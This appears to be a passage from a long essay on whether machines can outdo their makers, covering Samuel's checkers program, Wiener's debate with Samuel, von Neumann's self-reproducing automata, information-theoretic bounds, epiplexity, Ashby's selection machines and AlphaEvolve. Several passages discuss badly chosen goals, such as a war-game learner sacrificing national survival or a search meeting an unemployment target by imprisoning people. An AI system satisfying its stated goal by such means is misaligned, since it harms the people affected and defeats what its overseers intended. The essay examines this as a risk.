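The program improved quickly but erratically over its first 28 games. At least twenty different features had the largest weight at some point. Samuel called its play in the first seven games "extremely poor". By the third set of seven, some fairly good amateurs found it tricky but beatable, and by the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. Even then, it had not learned to win a standard ending with two kings against one.

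Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to beat the person who had written its program. He had given the program the rules, the aim of gaining pieces and an incomplete list of features, but he did not know the right weights for those features, or even whether some of them should count for or against a player. The program learned this from the games, which fits the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's view that a machine can get ability from sources other than its designer.

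Samuel did limit what the program could learn, because it could not invent its own features. Eight years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) reported no progress on this problem. The program's learning had soon reached a plateau, and Samuel blamed the list of features that people had written for it.

### How strong was it?

Samuel described himself as not a very good player, so beating him did not take great skill. The program's wider reputation came from a single game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM called one of the best in the country. In an account reproduced in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist who later built the much stronger checkers program Chinook, found that Nealey's record did not support IBM's claim. IBM had also called Nealey a former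 state champion, but he first won the state title in 1966, and he did not play in the major tournaments.

According to Chinook's analysis, the game was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he gave up the last guard on his back row, let the program have a king and got nothing in return. Nine moves later the program blundered and Nealey could have drawn, but he missed the chance. He believed the machine had played a perfect ending. The two played six more games by post, starting the next year, and Nealey won one and drew five.

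The program did badly against the best players. Schaeffer writes that it lost all eight games it played in 1966 against Walter Hellman, the world champion, and his challenger Derek Oldbury. Samuel dated a match with Hellman to 1965 and recorded four losses by post and a draw in one hurried game over the board. Both accounts put the program well below master level. Samuel admitted in a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), that even non-masters had found ways to lead a later version into positions it handled very badly. He also called the program's improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the learning method had much merit.

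The program therefore shows that a machine can surpass one maker at one task. No machine surpassed the best human checkers players until decades later, though many journalists and scientists thought this one had.

### The 1960 exchange in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He rejected the idea that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a December 1959 lecture published in *Science* the following May, he argued that machines can and do "transcend some of the limitations of their designers" (Wiener, 1960). He used checkers programs like Samuel's as evidence. He reported that learning programs were clearly better at checkers than their programmers after 10 to 20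 hours, and that people who had played them found originality in both their tactics and their strategy.

Wiener's warning depended more on speed than on originality. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, but perhaps only after it had finished its task, just as a driver may react only after the car has hit the wall. So a machine could outdo people, and do harm, without being more intelligent than they are. The danger was greatest if people had given it the wrong goal. For example, a machine that learned from badly designed war games might win on points at the cost of national survival.

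He did not think machines were about to overtake the brain. He ranked machines by level. The simplest play games by a fixed policy, and those at the next level improve their policy by learning from past games. He expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time, though that level might keep moving up. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, he said machines would not learn more than people for a long time, "if ever".

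Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in, unless it malfunctions (*Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Today in Science History). Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes the same sentence with the words "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

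Despite the tone of their exchange, both men accepted that the program followed its instructions and had beaten its programmer. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" allow for moves and weights that nobody foresaw. His slogan is true if "put in" covers everything that follows from the rules and the games played, but his own paper refutes it if "put in" covers only what the programmer knew, because Samuel did not know the weights.

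Wiener answered the slogan in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He wrote that the machine's skill had "in one sense" been built in, but that Samuel could not have foreseen all its new habits, or he would have had no trouble beating it. This reasoning works for a flawed player such as Samuel's program, because someone who knew all its replies in advance could look for a line of play that beat it. It does not work for every machine, since the programmer of a perfect noughts-and-crosses player can foresee every move it makes and still never win. Wiener added that Samuel lost rather consistently for a considerable period, then improved with instruction and practice until he could win. Yet Burck's article "Will the computer outwit man?", published in *Fortune* in October 1964, reported that the program now consistently beat Samuel. The program may have improved in the meantime, or one of the accounts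 may be mistaken.

Samuel and Wiener's real disagreement was about danger. Samuel seems to have thought that a machine without a will of its own was nothing to fear, and two decades later he still described Wiener's concern as an "almost paranoid obsession" (Samuel, 1981). Wiener warned that even a machine without a will could be dangerous if its goal was badly chosen and it acted too fast for people to correct it. Samuel's 1959 paper contains a small example of a badly chosen goal. If the programmer reverses the sign of the term for piece advantage, the program plays to lose its pieces, and learning only makes it better at losing them. The machine carries out the programmer's instruction exactly, and the result is the opposite of what the programmer wanted. Wiener had the better argument about danger, but a machine's potential to do harm is not a measure of its intelligence.

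They also disagreed about whether people must stay ahead. Samuel told Burck that the program won through memory, accuracy and speed, and used only what people could know. He thought that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than the machine will have, so people would necessarily stay ahead. His own work only partly supports this. He had to understand how to make a program learn, which may well be harder than checkers, but he did not have to understand checkers well enough to play as well as the program did.

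Samuel mentioned one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that adjusted its own connections. He put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain at about the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night. Today's large models are networks whose connections change through training, though they are not copies of the brain. People needed to understand only the training procedure to build such systems, which have since proved theorems that their makers could not.

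Some of Samuel's colleagues readily chose the mechanical view of people over magic. Burck reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, considered a person exactly as determinate as a computer, with a first program supplied by the genes. But whether people have free will does not affect whether a machine can beat them at checkers.

### Obedient slaves and the Lovelace Test

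Armer discussed the argument that a computer is merely an obedient slave. He denied that following instructions limits a computer to the abilities of the person who wrote them. A passage in Creative Computing (1977) makes the same point and also denies that programmers can accurately predict what their programs will do. The comparison with slavery itself undermines the argument, because a Roman could order an enslaved Greek mathematician to solve a problem that the Roman could not solve himself. Wiener doubted that such obedience would last. He thought complete subservience and complete intelligence were incompatible, and that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their less intelligent Roman masters.

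Some researchers have tried to turn Lovelace's word "originate" into a test. Pattern-recognition researchers in the early 1950s already cared about it, and the historian Mendon-Plasek, in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, finds that they often justified machine learning by its apparent capacity for originality. In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a stricter standard, in a paper called *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. A machine passes if it meets three conditions:

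1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. It does so by a process that it can repeat, not through a hardware fault.
3. Its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output from its architecture, its stored knowledge and its core functions.

This test is harder to pass than Turing's test of surprise, because the designer gets time to investigate. Bringsjord and Ferrucci wrote BRUTUS, a program that produced short stories about betrayal, and it fails the test because they can explain how it produces them. Samuel's program would also fail, because he could have printed out the weights and traced the search behind any move, but he would still have lost the game. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a machine is less able than its maker.

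A more serious objection is that the test makes originality depend on what the designer can explain. Suppose a program writes a story this year and nobody can explain how. Ten years later, researchers develop better tools and trace every step. The program and the story have not changed, but the program no longer passes the test. A defender could reply that the program only seemed original, just as a conjuring trick seems impossible until someone shows how it works. That reply is consistent, but it implies that a complete explanation of a composer's brain would show that the composer had never originated anything either.

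The result of the test also depends on what counts as an explanation. If it is enough to say that a language model was trained to predict text and then generated some, every language model fails, however good its work. If the designer has to trace how billions of numbers in the model produced a particular output, a model might pass by writing a dull limerick.

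## Must a maker be more complex than what it makes?

Samuel believed that a teacher needs a higher order of understanding than the machine it teaches. This is a special case of a much older idea, that an effect can contain only what was already in its cause in some form. If the idea holds for everything, a machine's makers must already have whatever the machine ends up with, however it learns.

### Descartes's principle and the argument from design

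In the third of his *Meditations* (1641), the philosopher René Descartes argued that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect, because the effect has nowhere else to get it from. A stone, for instance, can be produced only by something that contains everything in the stone, in the same form or a higher one. Descartes used this principle to argue that God exists. He had an idea of an infinite being, and concluded that a finite mind could not be the source of that idea.

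In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes applied the same reasoning to machines. If someone has the idea of a very intricate machine, we can ask whether that person saw such a machine, studied mechanics or was clever enough to invent it. Whatever the cause of the idea, he thought, it must actually contain all the intricacy that the idea only represents.

The argument from design uses a similar principle to reason from a product back to its maker. In *Natural Theology* (1802), the clergyman William Paley wrote that anyone who found a watch on a heath would infer a watchmaker. He thought that living things, which are far more intricate, must have a far greater maker. Paley also imagined a watch containing moulds, lathes and files that produced other watches. He thought this would increase our admiration for the first watchmaker, because a watch would make another watch only in the sense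 that a stream grinds corn in a mill.

Turned against machines that surpass their makers, the principle gives this argument:

1. Whatever a product has, its causes already had in at least equal degree.
2. The only causes of a machine's intelligence are its makers.
3. So a machine cannot have more intelligence than its makers.

The argument depends mainly on its first premise, which treats intelligence as something a maker can pass on only if it already has it. Many abilities don't work that way. The builders of a crane that lifts twenty tonnes can't lift twenty tonnes themselves. Descartes could reply that they have this power in a higher form, as knowledge of levers and motors. But in that sense Samuel also had his program's superior skill at checkers, since he knew how to write a program that learns, and he still lost to it. This reading saves the premise, but the premise then no longer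 rules out a machine that outperforms its maker.

Descartes held that a substance has more reality than its properties and that an infinite substance has more than a finite one. A person and a machine are both finite, so this scale gives no obvious reason to rank one above the other. Anyone who concludes that a machine can't be more intelligent than its maker has to assume separately that Descartes's rule about reality also applies to intelligence.

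The second premise is also doubtful if "maker" means one person. In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), a character imagines admiring the carpenter who built a fine ship, then discovering that he was a "stupid mechanic" who copied an art that others had slowly improved through trial and error. Humanity as a whole might still be the ship's maker. But storms also helped to improve the designs by sinking the worse ships, a process that required no knowledge of shipbuilding.

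### Von Neumann's two intuitions

Von Neumann took up the problem in the last of his five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He used the word "complication" for what a maker might pass on, and described it as "the potentiality to do things". He meant how complex an object's purposeful operations are, not how complex the object itself is. A heap of gravel would need a very long description, but it has hardly any complication in this sense because it does almost nothing.

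Von Neumann then pointed out that two opposite statements can each seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and an automaton that builds another seems to need a complete description of it and rules for building it. So complication should fall from maker to product. But living things regularly produce others like themselves, and their descendants have become much more elaborate through evolution. Von Neumann found it inconceivable that the earliest organisms contained any description of the later ones.

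His solution was to propose a critical size. An automaton with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only automata simpler than itself, but a larger one can build others as complicated as itself or more so, and the process can become "explosive" if it is properly arranged. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions if the parts came in one or two dozen simple kinds, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

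### How a machine can build its equal

To show that a machine need not be more complex than what it makes, von Neumann designed one that builds a copy of itself. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes the setting as a lake with an endless supply of parts floating on its surface. The parts include switches, delays, girders, sensors, artificial muscles, and devices that join or cut. A machine made of these parts floats among them, recognises the ones it needs, picks them up and assembles them.

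The choice of parts matters because, as von Neumann warned, parts as capable as whole organisms would leave nothing to explain, while starting from atoms would obscure the question with details of physics and chemistry.

The machine works from a tape, which is a zigzag chain of girders. An extra girder sticking out at a joint stands for 1, and a bare joint stands for 0. In this code, someone can write out the steps for building any machine X. If we call the resulting tape φ(X), the design has three units:

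- A, the constructor, reads φ(X) and builds X, using up the tape as it goes.
- B, the copier, takes φ(X) and produces two copies of it.
- C, the controller, switches A and B on at the right times and joins the results together.

Neither A nor B alone contradicts the old principle. A builds a machine from a description, but the description is as complex as the machine. B only copies a tape, and two copies are no more complex than one.

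Now let X be the whole machine, A + B + C, and give it the tape φ(A + B + C). Von Neumann's procedure runs as follows:

1. C has B make two copies of the tape.
2. C has A build a new A + B + C from one of the copies.
3. C attaches the other copy to the new machine and lets it go.

The new machine has everything the old one started with. The old one no longer has a tape, so B has to make a third copy if both are to reproduce again. Von Neumann explained that the design isn't circular because he had defined A, B and C to work for any X before he chose A, B and C together as the X.

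The history *From Idea to Reality* identifies the tape's two uses as the essential feature of the design: the constructor follows the tape as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Without the copying step, the tape would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on forever.

### How the offspring can do more

Von Neumann next added a fourth unit, D, which could be any automaton. If the parent is A + B + C and its tape describes A + B + C + D, the offspring has a D that the parent lacks. A defender of the old principle can fairly reply that the tape already described D.

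A random change to the tape is harder to dismiss. If the change falls in the part that describes D, the offspring gets a different unit, D′, and passes D′ on to its own offspring. Suppose D is a checkers player like Samuel's, with a weight of 3 for mobility, and a stray girder turns the 3 into a 5, which happens to be the better value. The offspring then plays better than its parent, although the parent contained no information that 5 was better and its designer didn't know it either.

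Most changes are harmful. Von Neumann noted that an error in the description of A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile. An error in the parent's own machinery usually stops it from reproducing properly. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, uses this difference to distinguish an object's code from its machine. The constructor builds the offspring's machine afresh from the code, so the offspring inherits changes to the code but not changes to the parent's machine.

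Random errors can therefore produce a better offspring, but improvements accumulate only if something keeps the rare good changes and discards the rest. Ashby based his own account of machine ability on this kind of selection.

### What von Neumann did not prove

The design shows that a machine can build its equal, or something with an extra unit. It does not show that complication can rise, because von Neumann had no way to measure it. "We do not now know what complication is," he told his audience, and he expected a definition to come only from studying critical examples in detail, as had happened with energy and entropy in physics. In the manuscript he began in 1952, he promised positive answers to questions about construction and self-reproduction, but wrote that the question of whether automata could progress from simpler to more complicated and more efficient types first needed a clearer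 formulation. The logician John Myhill later supplied one measure by asking which theorems a machine's offspring can prove.

Barry McMullin, an engineer at Dublin City University, reassessed this work in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2000. He argued that many readers saw self-reproduction as von Neumann's main achievement and then wondered why the design was so elaborate. Far simpler things copy themselves. Doubrovinski gives the extreme case of a grid on which any cell next to a 1 becomes a 1, so the 1s spread.

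In McMullin's view, von Neumann's real problem was how machines could build more complicated machines, and self-reproduction was only part of the answer. The same A, B and C can build an unlimited range of machines, and changes to the tape lead from simple ones to complicated ones without anyone redesigning the constructor. A line of machines wouldn't necessarily follow that path, though, and McMullin noted that von Neumann's machines were too fragile to evolve in practice. McMullin's account of the lecture seems right to me, since von Neumann starts from evolution and treats copying as a step towards it.

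Even a machine that can pass on its mutations may never become more complex. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) points out that von Neumann's example contains no source of variation, so it would copy itself without evolving. Adding variation may not be enough. In the early 1950s the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli simulated a row of squares containing whole numbers that copied themselves and sometimes mutated. *From Idea to Reality* recounts that the system adapted and then settled down, and that Barricelli complained his numbers would never become anything more than numbers.

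He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with help from another number nearby. Groups of cooperating numbers emerged. Some repaired damage, and some lived as parasites on others. In 1960 he had rival groups play a simple game for space, and in several runs a growing share of them played with some skill. Results varied, though, and in at least one run a parasite stopped the improvement. So complexity can grow in such a system, but reproduction and mutation do not guarantee it.

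### The theorem on generation rank

Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), engineers at the University of Michigan, proved a version of von Neumann's threshold in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*. They replaced complication with "generation rank", which roughly reflects how many generations of descendants a machine can have. Suppose a factory can build lathes, the lathes can make screwdrivers, and the screwdrivers can make nothing. The factory can have two generations of descendants, a lathe one, and a screwdriver none.

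They proved that rank usually falls from parent to offspring and never recovers, and that a machine can avoid this decline if and only if its rank reaches a certain threshold. From this they derived the minimum information needed to specify such a machine and the minimum length of its description in a given language. *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (2018) extends the framework to groups of machines that build together, so a team can reproduce itself even if none of its members can alone.

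Kabamba and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated robot arm that assembles another arm from its components. Small errors in placing the parts grew from one generation to the next until an arm could no longer build a working successor. When the arm sensed and corrected its errors, the decline stopped. The calculated thresholds predicted both outcomes.

This gives von Neumann's claim a precise meaning, but only for reproduction. A chess program that builds nothing has the lowest possible rank, however well it plays, while a machine that copies itself and does nothing else meets the threshold. The theorem therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that a machine can be more intelligent than its makers.

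Some researchers now look for a similar threshold in language models. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) hypothesize that a model can keep improving itself only if it can form and use a sufficiently complete description of its own workings. They acknowledge that no single measure of a language model's complexity exists. Von Neumann faced much the same problem in 1949.

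### The old principle in bits

Description length offers a measure that von Neumann lacked, and with it a modern version of Descartes's principle that mathematicians can prove:

K(output) ≤ K(program) + K(input) + c

The proof combines the shortest description of the program, the shortest description of the input, and a fixed piece of code that runs the program on the input. Together they form a program that produces the output, so the shortest program for the output can't be longer. The constant c is the length of the fixed code, which is the same for every program and input.

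If a team writes a million-bit training program and runs it on data with a description length of ten billion bits, the resulting model might fill a trillion bits of storage, but its description length can't exceed about 10.001 billion bits. Any random choices the program makes count as part of the input. This limit doesn't by itself show that a machine never contains more than its makers put in.

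But the team wrote only a million of those bits, so the model can have a far greater description length than anything the team wrote. If the data came from a telescope, most of the bits didn't come from humanity either. Description length is also a poor measure of ability. Adding a file of a million coin flips to a program almost always increases its description length by about a million bits but doesn't make the program better at anything.

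A second result, the data processing inequality, concerns what data can reveal about something else. If W is a fact about the world, X is data about it and Y is anything computed from X alone, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. If a photograph of a number plate is too blurred to distinguish an 8 from a B, no processing of the photograph will reveal which it was. Software with a list of existing plates might guess better, but that list is additional data.

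This limit applies to machines, because no amount of intelligence can recover a fact from data that contain no trace of it. But many hard problems, unlike the blurred plate, come with all the information needed to solve them. In chess, the rules and the position on the board already determine which moves are best, and the player's difficulty is working them out.

### Perfect chess from a short program

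A programmer who knows only the rules of chess can write a program that plays perfectly in about a page of code. The program tries every legal move, then every reply, and continues until each possible game ends, counting very long games as draws. It then works backwards from the final results, as Samuel's program did from its scores, so it doesn't need weights or a way to judge unfinished positions. With enough time, it would never lose a game it could have drawn or draw one it could have won.

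This chess program has a tiny description length. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and that the search takes only a short program. Yet the program would beat its programmer and every grandmaster. The bound on description length holds, but it places no useful limit on how well the program plays.

The program lacks computing time. Shannon estimated in 1950 that a machine checking one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move in chess. The bounds don't account for this time because they count the bits in a program, not the steps it takes to run.

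A defender of the old principle could answer that only machines that finish in time matter, and these need knowledge the short program lacks. This objection has some merit. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself, without any human games, relied on networks with tens of millions of adjustable numbers. Its makers supplied the rules and a fairly simple learning procedure, so the values of those numbers must have come from somewhere else.

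### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues argue that the computation itself produced this information. They define a quantity called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. For data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible data and runs within the limit. They choose the one that minimises

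|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

- |P| is the length of the program in bits.
- E[log₂ 1/P(X)] is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data once the program has made its predictions.

The length of the winning program is the epiplexity. The second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this observer. Both depend on the time available, as an invented example shows.

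| Program | Length in bits | Further bits needed | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 1,000 | 300,000 | 301,000 | One second |
| Detailed | 50,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 | One hour |
| Exhaustive | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | A trillion years |

If these are the only candidates, an observer with one second has to use the crude program, so the epiplexity is 1,000 bits. With an hour, it is 50,000 bits. With unlimited time, it falls to 2,000 bits, because the short exhaustive program explains everything. AlphaZero's networks resemble the detailed program, and a complete search of chess resembles the exhaustive one.

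Finzi and colleagues measured this effect with rows of 64 cells, each containing 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates every cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30, whose results they could not distinguish from random ones. They kept improving slowly on rule 54 as they found more structure, so its epiplexity, or amount of learnable structure, was much higher, even though all three rules are the same length.

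In another experiment, a simple program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities. The models saw part of the table and learned to estimate the rest from the sequence, and their predictions came close to the theoretical best. The program never estimated anything, because it had the whole table. The models had therefore acquired a method that was absent from the source of their data. This is hard to reconcile with Descartes's first premise unless "the cause" also includes the training and all its computation.

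High epiplexity doesn't guarantee ability, because a model may learn structure that is useless for the task. The evidence linking the two is modest. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves first and the other with the final position first. The position-first format had higher epiplexity. After further training, the models first trained on that format were no better at chess puzzles but were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

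The measurements are also estimates based on neural networks, since nobody can search through every possible program. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how far the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the length of the program, but they have not proved this. If they are right, then for makers and machines with limited time, a product can contain more usable information than the instructions that produced it.

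## Where could a machine get ability that its designer lacks?

In March 1952, at a Macy conference in New York, Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, one person who plays moderately well. The Macy conferences were a series of meetings where mathematicians, engineers, biologists and psychologists discussed cybernetics. To rule out a machine that wins by examining more moves than its designer can, Ashby imagined that both look equally far ahead, say three moves. Each then has to judge which position is more promising, and the machine can win only by judging better.

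Samuel never played his checkers program with equal search, because it searched far more positions than he could. The program's practice games against itself were closer to an equal comparison. Its two versions, Alpha and Beta, searched in the same way and differed only in their weights, so Alpha's wins came from better judgement. But this judgement was better than the program's own earlier judgement, not necessarily better than Samuel's.

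### Rules that the designer would never propose

Designers can't type in better rules of judgement than the ones they have. Ashby's solution was to use a random source to vary the machine's rules, then keep the ones that did better in play. In an invented example, the designer of a chess machine might believe that a bishop is always worth the same as a knight. Random variation might make the bishop worth half a knight, or two knights, or slightly more than a knight when its owner still has both bishops. Most such rules would lose games, and the machine would drop them. If the rule about having both bishops won more often, the machine would keep it and start varying it, and would then have a better rule about bishops than its designer did.

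Ashby had been thinking along these lines for years. In a 1946 letter quoted by Greif (2018), Turing told him that a computer could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them", and said he had been hoping to make his own machine do this. The machine would need no new hardware, because it was a universal machine.

### The objections at the Macy conference

Two engineers at the conference were not persuaded. Julian Bigelow, who had been chief engineer of von Neumann's computer at Princeton, said that noise adds no information. He was right, because the output of a random source has no connection with chess and so can't reduce anyone's uncertainty about which rules are good.

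The results of games can give a machine ability that its designer lacks. Suppose a random source has produced 1,024 rules, one of which is the best. Picking it out takes 10 bits of information, because 2^10 = 1,024. A game that ends in a win or a loss supplies at most one bit, so the machine has to play at least ten games. In practice it needs many more, because a good rule sometimes loses and a bad one sometimes wins. Ashby (1953) similarly noted in *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* that trials are good because "they bring information".

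Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at MIT, said that systematic trial would do as well as random trial, and in general he was right. A machine that works through every rule on a long list will eventually reach the one about pairs of bishops, and the list can easily include rules that its designer would never propose. Randomness helps mainly when a fixed order happens to begin in a bad region, which was Turing's reason for wanting a random element. Ashby's argument would therefore hold without the noise, but a machine that tries rules in order still needs the results of play as much as one that tries them at random.

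Bigelow also said that judgement cannot be separated from analysis. This objection is harder to answer, because Ashby's question depends on separating them. A player who sees at a glance that a position is winning reaches the same verdict as a longer calculation would. Samuel's program used this connection when it adjusted its weights to match the scores it got by looking further ahead. Better judgement may therefore be only the stored results of earlier analysis. Even so, the machine would have done that analysis itself, in games its designer might never have seen, and it would still beat its designer when both looked only three moves ahead.

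### The environment's share in the design

Ashby published his answer the same year in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. He argued that a machine can show more design than its designer put into it, if the designer arranges for it to use information from its own experience. In his view, the true designer is then the builder combined with the environment that sends the machine information. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, which reprints several of his papers, connects this paper with the argument from design.

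For a chess machine, the environment consists of its opponents and the rules of the game. The human designer deserves some credit for exposing the machine to them, but may still lack the ability the machine gains as a result. Similarly, a parent who pays for piano lessons deserves some credit for the child's playing, but may be unable to play the piano.

Ashby tried to calculate how large each share was. In his journal he worked out that specifying a machine with n states takes n log n bits. A machine with eight states takes 24 bits, because specifying which state follows each of the eight takes 3 bits. If the designer chooses what follows five of the states and trials determine what follows the other three, the designer has supplied 15 of the 24 bits. Ashby added that this fraction is meaningful only if no variety is lost between the designer's choices and the finished machine. The fraction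 also doesn't measure how much the bits matter to the machine's ability, since the 9 bits from trials might be the ones that make it play well or might concern states that never come up in a game.

### Selection as something to amplify

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby extended the argument from chess to problems in general. He held that solving a problem always means selecting an answer from a set of possible answers, and that producing the possibilities is easy. His example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 signs, 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. Ashby then treated a molecule's turns to left and right after collisions as binary digits, and calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than 100,000 times a second. But they produce the false equation cos²x + sin²x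 = 2 just as often. A child who learns mathematics stops writing the false versions, and so becomes more selective and less productive. Ashby concluded that people should admire geniuses for how well they sort good ideas from bad, rather than for producing them.

This works only because the equation is so short. At the same rate, a particular string ten symbols longer would turn up in that cubic centimetre about once every 30,000 years. For anything as long as a proof or a useful program, producing the right candidate at all is a large part of the problem.

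Ashby wanted designers to use a little selection to bring a much larger selector into action, as a gardener does by choosing a sieve that then picks the stones out of the soil. A critic might say that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer. Ashby compared this critic to a medieval engineer who knew about levers and pulleys and concluded that no machine could give out more work than a man put in. But a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running. Energy is conserved when he lifts the coal and again when it burns, but the burning releases far more than the lifting took.

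He measured selection in bits. Choosing one thing from N equally likely possibilities is a selection of log₂ N bits. Suppose a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Deciding on Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The man's one-bit selection has led to a 15.6-bit selection.

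The other 14.6 bits come from the directory, whose compilers had already matched names to numbers. Ashby could accept this, since the stoker's extra power likewise comes from the coal. But the example makes selection look like a poor measure of intelligence. Looking up a number takes no knowledge of plumbing, and choosing between Brown and Green might have taken more thought. The figure also depends on which set of possibilities one starts with, as Ashby acknowledged. Someone who already knew the call would go to Brown or Green would learn only one bit from seeing which number the secretary dialled.

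Ashby changed his mind about whether his best-known machine, the homeostat, was an amplifier. He wrote in his journal in 1953 that it was not, and in 1954 that it was. The homeostat had four connected boxes of electrical components, each with a needle, and each box disturbed the others. When the needles would not settle at the centre, the machine switched to another of about 300,000 random combinations of settings, and kept switching until one held all four needles steady. Ashby had not foreseen which combinations would work.

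### The cost of searching

A machine that tries every possibility may never finish. Ashby imagined a problem with 1,000 components, each with 100 possible values, and a machine that makes one trial a second.

| How the machine searches | Trials needed at most | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every combination of all the components | 100^1000 | More than 10^1992 years |
| Settles each component separately | 100,000 | A little over a day |
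| Halves the remaining possibilities with each test | About 6,644 | Under two hours |

Faster hardware barely helps with the first method, which would still take more than 10^1980 years at a million trials every microsecond. The third method is the theoretical minimum, because just writing down the answer takes about 6,644 binary digits.

The second method requires a way to detect partial success. A well-made safe gives no sign when only one dial is right, so if it has four dials with ten digits each, a thief may have to try 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 40 trials are enough, because the thief can find each digit separately.

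Ashby's own example of a hopeless search contains a mistake. He supposed that White and Black have ten chessmen each, that each man has about six moves, and that the machine considers two moves by each side. He calculated that checking all the possibilities at a million a second would take nearly a billion billion years. He counted as if all ten men moved at every turn, but in chess only one does. That leaves about 60 choices a turn and 13 million possibilities in total, which the machine could check in 13 seconds. His general point still holds, because looking ten moves ahead for each side would take about 10^22 years.

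Ashby gave several reasons why real problems might be easier than these totals suggest. A machine can search a model in place of the real thing, as the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams did when they worked out the position of Neptune on paper. If small changes in a design make only small changes in the result, the machine can improve the design step by step without testing every possibility. Ashby thought chess was a misleading test for mechanical brains because it so often lacks this smoothness. Moving a rook by one square, for example, can transform a position. Knowledge from similar problems can also rule out many possibilities before the search begins.

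Ashby hoped to apply the method to society, for example to find an organisation that would keep unemployment below 100,000, violent crimes below ten a week and every family's income above £500 a year. He listed the ratio of coal to oil production, investment in heavy industry and the difference between skilled and unskilled wages among the things to be settled. Such a problem seems hard to divide into parts, because the best value for each of these clearly depends on the others. Ashby suggested that many economic quantities stay constant for long enough to break the problem into temporary parts, but he admitted that nobody had studied the question adequately.

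The test of success is just as doubtful. Unemployment responds slowly to policy and also depends on harvests, wars and much else, so a trial might last for years without showing whether the policy had worked. A bad policy could also pass the test: if a government got unemployment below 100,000 by imprisoning people without jobs, Ashby's machine would stop searching because the condition was met. This is the same danger as Wiener's badly chosen goals. The method can find answers that nobody has thought of, but it needs a reliable way to recognise them and, for large problems, some way to make progress one part at a time.

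### Language models in place of noise

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google's AI laboratory announced in May 2025, applies this method to problems whose answers a computer can score. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes it as a combination of language models, which propose programs, and automated evaluators. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a run goes as follows:

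1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores other programs.
2. AlphaEvolve takes programs from its database and asks a language model to change them.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best of the correct ones go into the database, and the cycle repeats.

The system also keeps some variety among its programs, so it doesn't commit itself too early to one approach.

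*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) studies a problem that shows why the evaluator can be so much simpler than the search. The aim is to fill a grid with as many 1s as possible while avoiding certain patterns. In a 3-by-3 grid, suppose no two rows may both have 1s in the same two columns. The rows 011, 101 and 110 satisfy this with six 1s, and seven are impossible. Checking a grid only requires counting its 1s and comparing its rows. Finding the best large grid is much harder, because every extra square doubles the number of ways to fill it.

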